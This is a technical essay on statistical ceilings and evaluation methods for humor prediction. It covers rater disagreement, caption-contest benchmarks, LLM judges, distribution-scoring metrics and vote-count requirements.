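Suppose a share p of the audience prefers joke A to joke B, and a model has to guess the choice of one randomly chosen person from the jokes alone. It is right with probability p if it picks A and 1 - p if it picks B, so no model can have an expected accuracy above the larger of p and 1 - p.

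If a share p of people pick A and the rest pick B, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1 - p)². For a 60/40 pair this is 52%, while a model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model can therefore match people more often than they match one another without having a better sense of humor.

The highest score a model can reach also depends on what counts as correct. Here are the figures for a 60/40 pair, with a randomly chosen person's score for comparison.

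| Correct answer | Best possible model | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 60% | 52% |
| Majority of 5 other people | 68% | 54% |
| Majority of 25 other people | 85% | 57% |
| Majority of the whole audience | 100% | 60% |

Most humor datasets don't report p for each pair, but average agreement between raters is enough to put limits on the ceiling. Suppose two raters agree 72% of the time on average. If every pair splits its audience equally unevenly, the larger share m has to satisfy m² + (1 - m)² = 0.72, so

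m = (1 + √(2 × 0.72 - 1)) / 2 = 0.83

At the other extreme, 44% of the pairs could be unanimous and the rest evenly split. Agreement would still be 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 72%, but the best predictor would also score 72%, because it would get all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others right. Any other mixture gives a maximum accuracy between 72% and 83%.

These limits apply to models that see only the jokes. In the earlier example of an audience with two opposite tastes, someone who knew each person's taste could predict 98% of the choices, even though the whole audience split 60/40.

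When a model is scored against average ratings, its highest expected correlation is the square root of the ratings' reliability. The average of four ratings of a Spanish tweet has a reliability of about 0.43, so the ceiling is √0.43, or about 0.66. A model that predicted the whole audience's average for each tweet exactly would reach this ceiling. A second panel of four raters would score lower because its averages also have sampling error.

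If a model's correlation with these labels is 0.50, dividing by the ceiling of 0.66 gives an estimated correlation of 0.76 with what the audience really thinks. With 20 ratings per tweet, the ceiling would rise to 0.89.

### Ceilings from label entropy

A ceiling is easy to calculate if we know what share of the audience would choose each label, but many datasets have only three to five raters per item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies how much having so few raters affects ceilings for emotion, offensiveness and irony.

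Some researchers estimate ceilings from entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread:

H = -Σ p_j log₂(p_j)

Here p_j is the share of people who give answer j. A unanimous joke has an entropy of 0 bits, a 90/10 split has 0.47, and a 60/40 split has 0.97. A result called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a minimum error rate e. If there are K possible answers,

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K - 1)

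where h(e) is the entropy of a split between e and 1 - e. With two answers, the last term is zero, and an entropy of 0.97 bits means that any predictor must be wrong at least 40% of the time. This is the same limit as before. With more than two answers, Fano's limit is usually too lenient, so for right-or-wrong scoring Inoshita uses the exact minimum error, which is 1 minus the largest share. Entropy is still useful for models that predict probabilities, because their average cross-entropy can't be lower than the entropy of people's answers.

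Small panels understate disagreement. If three people judge a joke that splits the population 60/40, they are unanimous 28% of the time and split two to one otherwise. Over many such panels, the apparent ceiling averages 76%, instead of the true 60%.

| Raters per joke | Average apparent entropy | Average apparent ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 bits | 76% |
| 5 | 0.80 bits | 70% |
| 25 | 0.94 bits | 62% |
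| Whole audience | 0.97 bits | 60% |

A model that scores 60% on such jokes has reached the highest possible score, but a team with three raters per joke would think the model could still gain 16 points.

Average agreement between pairs of raters doesn't have this bias. If three people judge each 60/40 joke, pairs of them agree 52% of the time on average, the same rate as in the whole audience. The formula above then puts the ceiling between 52% and 60%. This range is wide when jokes differ in how much they divide people, but it is a sensible check when each joke has only two or three votes.

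Inoshita compared several corrections on GoEmotions, a collection of texts with about 3.4 annotators each. Depending on the correction, between 38% and 103% of a standard classifier's errors appeared unavoidable. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the estimate is off. Under the most cautious assumptions, Inoshita could conclude only that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

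The irony data are closer to humor. An off-the-shelf classifier got 38.8% of labels wrong. By the cautious estimate, 36% of those errors were unavoidable, and by two other estimates, 60% to 67% were. These shares would probably be higher for a better model, because this classifier was not trained on the dataset and made avoidable errors as well.

Careless votes bias the ceiling in the opposite direction from small panels, because they look like real disagreement. Inoshita estimated that about 26% of the irony labels and 15% of the offensiveness labels were noise. Before correcting for this noise, irony seemed to have more unavoidable error than offensiveness, but afterward both had about 14%. These noise rates are uncertain because the method treats an annotator's unexplained departures from everyone else's answers as random. Like MACE, it would probably count some stable minority tastes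 as noise.

### What people score on caption pairs

In the *New Yorker* caption contest, the correct answer is the ranking that thousands of website visitors produced together. Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. both tested how often people match that ranking on easy pairs of captions, but the published scores range from 61% to 94%.

| Who judged | What they compared | Matched the website's ranking |
|---|---|---|
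| Individual Prolific workers | One caption from the top ten and one ranked about 1,000th | 60.8% |
| Five experts, average | The 1st and the 1,000th caption | 78.0% |
| Five experts, majority vote | The 1st and the 1,000th caption | 84.0% |
| Former cartoon editor | Ten top captions and ten ranked about 1,000th | 94.3% |

These figures are all below the ceiling, which is probably close to 100%. The top captions have so many ratings that a second crowd from the same website would rarely reverse an easy pair.

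The workers' 60.8% measures how often one person's preference matches the collective ranking of a different group, the website's visitors. A single visitor wouldn't always match that ranking either. Captions in the top ten average 1.82 on the scale from 1 to 3. As an invented example consistent with that average, suppose 40% of visitors rate a top-ten caption unfunny, 38% somewhat funny and 22% funny, and that the shares for a caption ranked 1,000th are 72%, 23% and 5%. If a visitor's two ratings are independent and ties are broken at random, the visitor would rank the two captions in the website's order about 68% of the time. A score in the sixties could therefore come from attentive people.

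The experts' 78% measures how well professionals who know the contest match its audience. Two experts chose the same caption in an easy pair about 72% of the time, excluding comparisons of an expert with himself, so the website's ranking matched a typical expert better than another expert did. Agreement between experts is therefore not a ceiling on how well a predictor can score. By the earlier formula, the best possible predictor would match a single expert's choices somewhere between 72% and 83% of the time, so the ranking may already be about as good a predictor as possible.

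Taking a majority vote removes some of the experts' individual quirks. If each expert had an independent 78% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of five would be right 93% of the time. The majority actually scored 84%, which suggests that the experts often disagreed with the website on the same pairs, perhaps because they share a professional taste. But that score comes from only 50 pairs, 42 of them right, and its 95% interval is 71% to 92%, so luck could explain the difference.

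This uncertainty also affects the claim that a fine-tuned GPT-4o performs at expert level. The model scored 84.7%, but on a larger set of pairs that included captions ranked 2nd to 10th as well as 1st. It also read descriptions of the cartoons, while the experts saw the drawings. The comparison would be more convincing if the model and the experts had judged the same 50 pairs.

The editor scored 94% on comparing groups of captions, which is easier than comparing single pairs because a judge who misjudges one caption out of ten can still choose the better group. The best of the five experts on single pairs was Robert Mankoff, who created the contest and scored 85.3%. He was probably also the editor in the other study. If so, much of the difference between 85% and 94% comes from comparing groups instead of single pairs.

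Workers were no more accurate when they compared groups of captions than when they compared single captions. If someone's impressions of different captions are independent, averaging over ten captions on each side should raise a score of 61% to about 81%, but the workers scored 57.5%. They may not have read all 20 captions carefully, or some of them may consistently prefer the kind of caption that the website's visitors dislike.

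Versions of GPT-4 scored 60.5% to 67% on single pairs and up to 77.5% on groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models judge funniness better than the average person does, but they measured how well the models and people each matched the website's visitors. The models had also received five example comparisons from other contests.

### Cards Against LLMs

*Cards Against Humanity* is a party game in which players complete a sentence on one card with a punchline from another. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used rounds from an online version, in which one player saw a prompt and picked the funniest of ten punchlines. They removed rounds that took less than 10 seconds or more than two minutes, then drew a random sample of 4,947. They gave each round to five language models twice, with the punchlines in a new order each time.

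| Predictor | Matched the player's choice |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% |
| Five language models | 13% to 18% |
| Most popular punchline, ignoring the prompt | 19.1% |
| Decision trees trained on players' choices | 19.8% |

Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models align modestly with human humor. That may be right, but they didn't measure a human ceiling, because only one player judged each round. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell a model's failure from disagreement between players.

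If the favorite punchline in each round gets 25% of players' choices and the other nine get about 8% each, two players would agree 12.5% of the time, and no model could exceed 25% accuracy. A model with 18% accuracy would agree with players more often than they agree with one another. That same accuracy would be poor if the favorite got 60%. The decision trees show only that the accuracy ceiling is at least about 20%.

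The popularity baseline is a fairer comparison for now. It learned from 84,110 rounds which punchlines players tend to choose, and it beat all five models without reading the prompt. The models had no examples of players' choices, so the result shows that knowing the audience helps, as it did for the fine-tuned caption judge. It doesn't show how much of players' humor the models could have understood.

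The models were much more consistent with themselves. Depending on the model, two runs picked the same punchline 49.5% to 63.3% of the time. The ceiling on how often a model can match people depends on how divided the players are, so a model's self-consistency can't be used to estimate it. A program that always chose the longest punchline would be perfectly consistent, even if people's choices had nothing to do with length. Agreement between different models, which ranged from 21% to 45%, can't be used either, because models can share a preference that players don't have. Four of the five picked punchlines about bodily functions in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people.

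Even when predicting the model itself, a predictor can score higher than the model's self-consistency, which the paper uses as a ceiling. If a model picks one punchline two-thirds of the time and another the rest of the time, two runs agree 56% of the time, but always guessing the more common punchline is right 67% of the time.

To measure the human ceiling, researchers would have to show the same ten punchlines to many players. Two players per round would be enough to set bounds on the ceiling, as with the joke pairs above.

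### LLM judges against two or three people

Many humor studies use an LLM judge and check it against a few people. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) trained a small model to write jokes and used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Three people also chose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs.

All three people agreed on 19 of the 60 pairs, or 31.7%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. This means that any given two of them agreed about 54% of the time on average. The ceiling on accuracy when predicting one person's choice was therefore between 54% and 65%.

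The judge matched 52.4% of the individual votes and the majority on 58.3% of the pairs. The second figure is 35 of 60 pairs, with a 95% interval from 46% to 70%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 12% of the time, although Ajayi and Mitra describe the result as "well above chance". The two match rates also imply that on the 19 pairs where all three people agreed, the judge agreed with them on only about nine, though a judge that had learned their shared preferences should have done best on those pairs.

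The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.412 for the judge and the three people together. But with two possible answers, the match rates above imply an alpha of at most about 0.07. Coding the votes by which model wrote the winning joke could explain the higher figure, since this inflates alpha as described earlier.

*HumorRank*, by the same two researchers, does use that coding. It reports an alpha of 0.416 for three people rating 90 pairs, and 0.432 with the Llama judge added. Both values are slightly below the alpha that coin tosses would produce if the study's nine models appeared and won equally often. Raters could also declare a tie, which complicates the calculation, but neither alpha is good evidence that the raters agreed beyond chance.

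*HumorRank* also reports that, for two of its annotators, agreement with the judge didn't differ significantly from their agreement with each other (p = 0.808). With 90 pairs, such a test would miss a true difference of 15 percentage points about half the time, so a much worse judge might also have shown no significant difference.

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other can still score below the maximum. On pairs where people split 60/40, two people agree 52% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a person 60% of the time.

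Adding more pairs wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the raters are a small sample. Suppose people differ in how often they match a judge, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average for three people would then have a standard error of at least 4.6 points, however many pairs they rated. The raters in both studies were also unusually similar. All were master's students, and Ajayi and Mitra chose their three from 12 candidates partly because those three agreed with one another.

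Two or three people are enough to catch a badly broken judge, such as one that always prefers the longer joke, but too few to show that a judge represents an audience. To test that, a team should recruit several dozen people from the intended audience, have them all choose the funnier joke in the same pairs, and check whether the judge predicts each person's choices better than another randomly chosen person does.

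### Scoring a predicted distribution

Testing a model that predicts how people's opinions split requires a score that compares the predicted split with the actual one. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning with Disagreements competition, which used different scores from the 2021 competition.

One of its datasets contains short conversations whose replies people rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. In one, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the shares are 50% for grade 1, 25% for grade 2 and 25% for grade 3. If p_j is the human share for grade j and q_j is the model's prediction, the main scores are:

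- Cross-entropy, -Σ p_j ln(q_j), the score used in the 2021 competition.
- Manhattan distance, Σ |p_j - q_j|, which adds up the differences between the shares.
- Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of probability that has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of grades it moves.

Lower is better for all of them.

| Prediction | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
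|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the human shares | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% on grade 1, 50% on grade 2 | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 50% on grade 1, 25% on grade 2, 25% on grade 6 | Infinite | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Equal shares for all six grades | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Cross-entropy gives both middle predictions the worst possible score because they assign no probability to grade 3, which one person chose. It gives the equal shares a better score, although they are much further from the human ratings. Manhattan distance gives both middle predictions the same score because it ignores that grade 6 is further from grade 3 than grade 2 is. Wasserstein distance accounts for this, so it is the best of the three for describing errors on a funniness scale.

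Leonardelli and colleagues stopped using cross-entropy because earlier research had found several of its properties counterintuitive. They used Manhattan distance to score irony, which is a yes-or-no question, and Wasserstein distance to score sarcasm.

The change causes a problem when each item has only a few raters. Suppose 70% of an audience finds a joke funny and five people rate it. A model that correctly predicts 70% will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.35 from the panel's shares. A model that predicts 80% will have an average distance of 0.33, so the less accurate prediction scores better. With a single rater, predicting 100% gives the best average score. Wasserstein distance has the same flaw, since with two answers it is half the Manhattan distance. Average cross-entropy and average squared error (the Brier score) are both lowest when the model predicts the audience's true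 shares, however few people rate the joke.

For humor datasets with about five votes per joke, I would therefore use squared error or cross-entropy to choose between models, and report Wasserstein distance to show how far off the predicted ratings are. Cross-entropy stays finite if the model gives every grade at least a small probability. A Wasserstein distance of 0.35 may be close to the best possible score, so I would calculate what a perfect model would get before deciding that a model needs improvement.

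The irony data in the competition had 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, and about five annotators usually labeled each exchange. The sarcasm data had 7,036 English replies, with four to six ratings each. Teams could predict the share of annotators who gave each answer, each annotator's own answer, or both. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, half as many as in the 2023 competition.

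The PromotionGo team came first in predicting shares for irony. It used XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and created extra training examples with methods such as swapping words. Two other teams had large language models predict each annotator's answer from that person's earlier answers, then combined the predictions into shares. Unlike a single score per joke, these shares can represent a divided audience.

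Another team gave its model the annotators' demographic details and found that nationality and ethnicity helped most, but in the humor experiment by Meaney and colleagues, such details didn't improve predictions for new raters. The irony data cover nine languages and many countries, so nationality may partly reflect differences in how people use a language. A different team asked a language model for several predictions and found that averaging them or taking a majority vote reliably improved the results, while choosing the single best-looking prediction, which works well in mathematics, did not.

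These results may not carry over to funniness, because nobody can provide a correct answer for how funny an audience should find a joke. Irony and sarcasm depend on what the writer meant, so annotators can be wrong about them. The people who wrote the sarcasm replies also rated how sarcastic they had intended to be.

### How many votes a contest needs

Suppose two joke-writing systems each write a joke for the same prompts and people vote for the funnier one. If system A wins a share p of votes in the long run, the number of independent votes needed to detect its lead is

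n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 - p))) / (p - 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the systems are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if there is one.

| System A's true share of votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

Votes on the same pair aren't independent, because a very good joke by A will win most of them even if A's other jokes are weak. If each pair gets m votes, a team has to multiply the total number of votes it would need if they were independent by 1 + (m - 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same pair and is about the same as Fleiss' kappa for the votes. Here is what a team needs to detect a 55% share if ρ is 0.20.

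| Votes per pair | Pairs needed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 5 | 280 | 1,410 |
| 20 | 190 | 3,760 |

The team needs at least about 160 pairs, however many votes each pair gets. Repeated votes by the same person require a similar correction, since someone who likes puns will keep voting for the system that writes them.

By this standard, most humor contests with human judges are too small for close comparisons. The human evaluation in *HumorGen* has 12 categories, such as one training method against another, each with five pairs and 15 votes. Even if the votes were independent, one side would need at least 12 of the 15 for a statistically significant result.

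*HumorRank* shows how misleading the intervals can be in a much larger contest. It had nine models write jokes for the 300 English headlines from MWAHAHA, the SemEval-2026 humor generation task. The Llama judge then compared every pair of models on every headline, for a total of 10,800 comparisons. These model judgments are separate from the human votes that decided the official competition. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, compared the same jokes. The table shows Bradley-Terry scores with 95% intervals, on a scale where the average is 1,000 and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

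| Model | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,308 (1,290 to 1,326) | 1,263 (1,246 to 1,280) |
| Kimi K2 | 1,157 (1,140 to 1,171) | 1,126 (1,114 to 1,140) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,115 (1,099 to 1,128) | 1,059 (1,044 to 1,070) |
| HumorGen-7B | 1,093 (1,079 to 1,109) | 1,101 (1,089 to 1,115) |

With the Llama judge, GPT-5 leads Kimi K2 by 151 points, so it should win about 70% of their comparisons. If human voters had the same preference, fewer than 50 independent votes would be enough to confirm it. Gemini leads HumorGen-7B by 22 points, so it should win only 53% of the time, and confirming that lead would take about 1,900 votes.

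The Qwen judge reverses that lead, and its intervals for the two models don't overlap. Gemini's score falls by 57 points from one judge to the other, although each interval gives an uncertainty of only about 15 points. The intervals account for which comparisons were sampled but not for the choice of judge.

The intervals may also be too narrow for a single judge. *HumorRank* calculates them by repeatedly resampling individual comparisons, as if all 10,800 were independent. But each joke appears in eight comparisons, so one excellent joke can produce eight wins. Resampling headlines, each with all its comparisons, would account for this. In a contest with human voters, the organizers should also resample voters, each with all their votes, so that the intervals also reflect who happened to vote.
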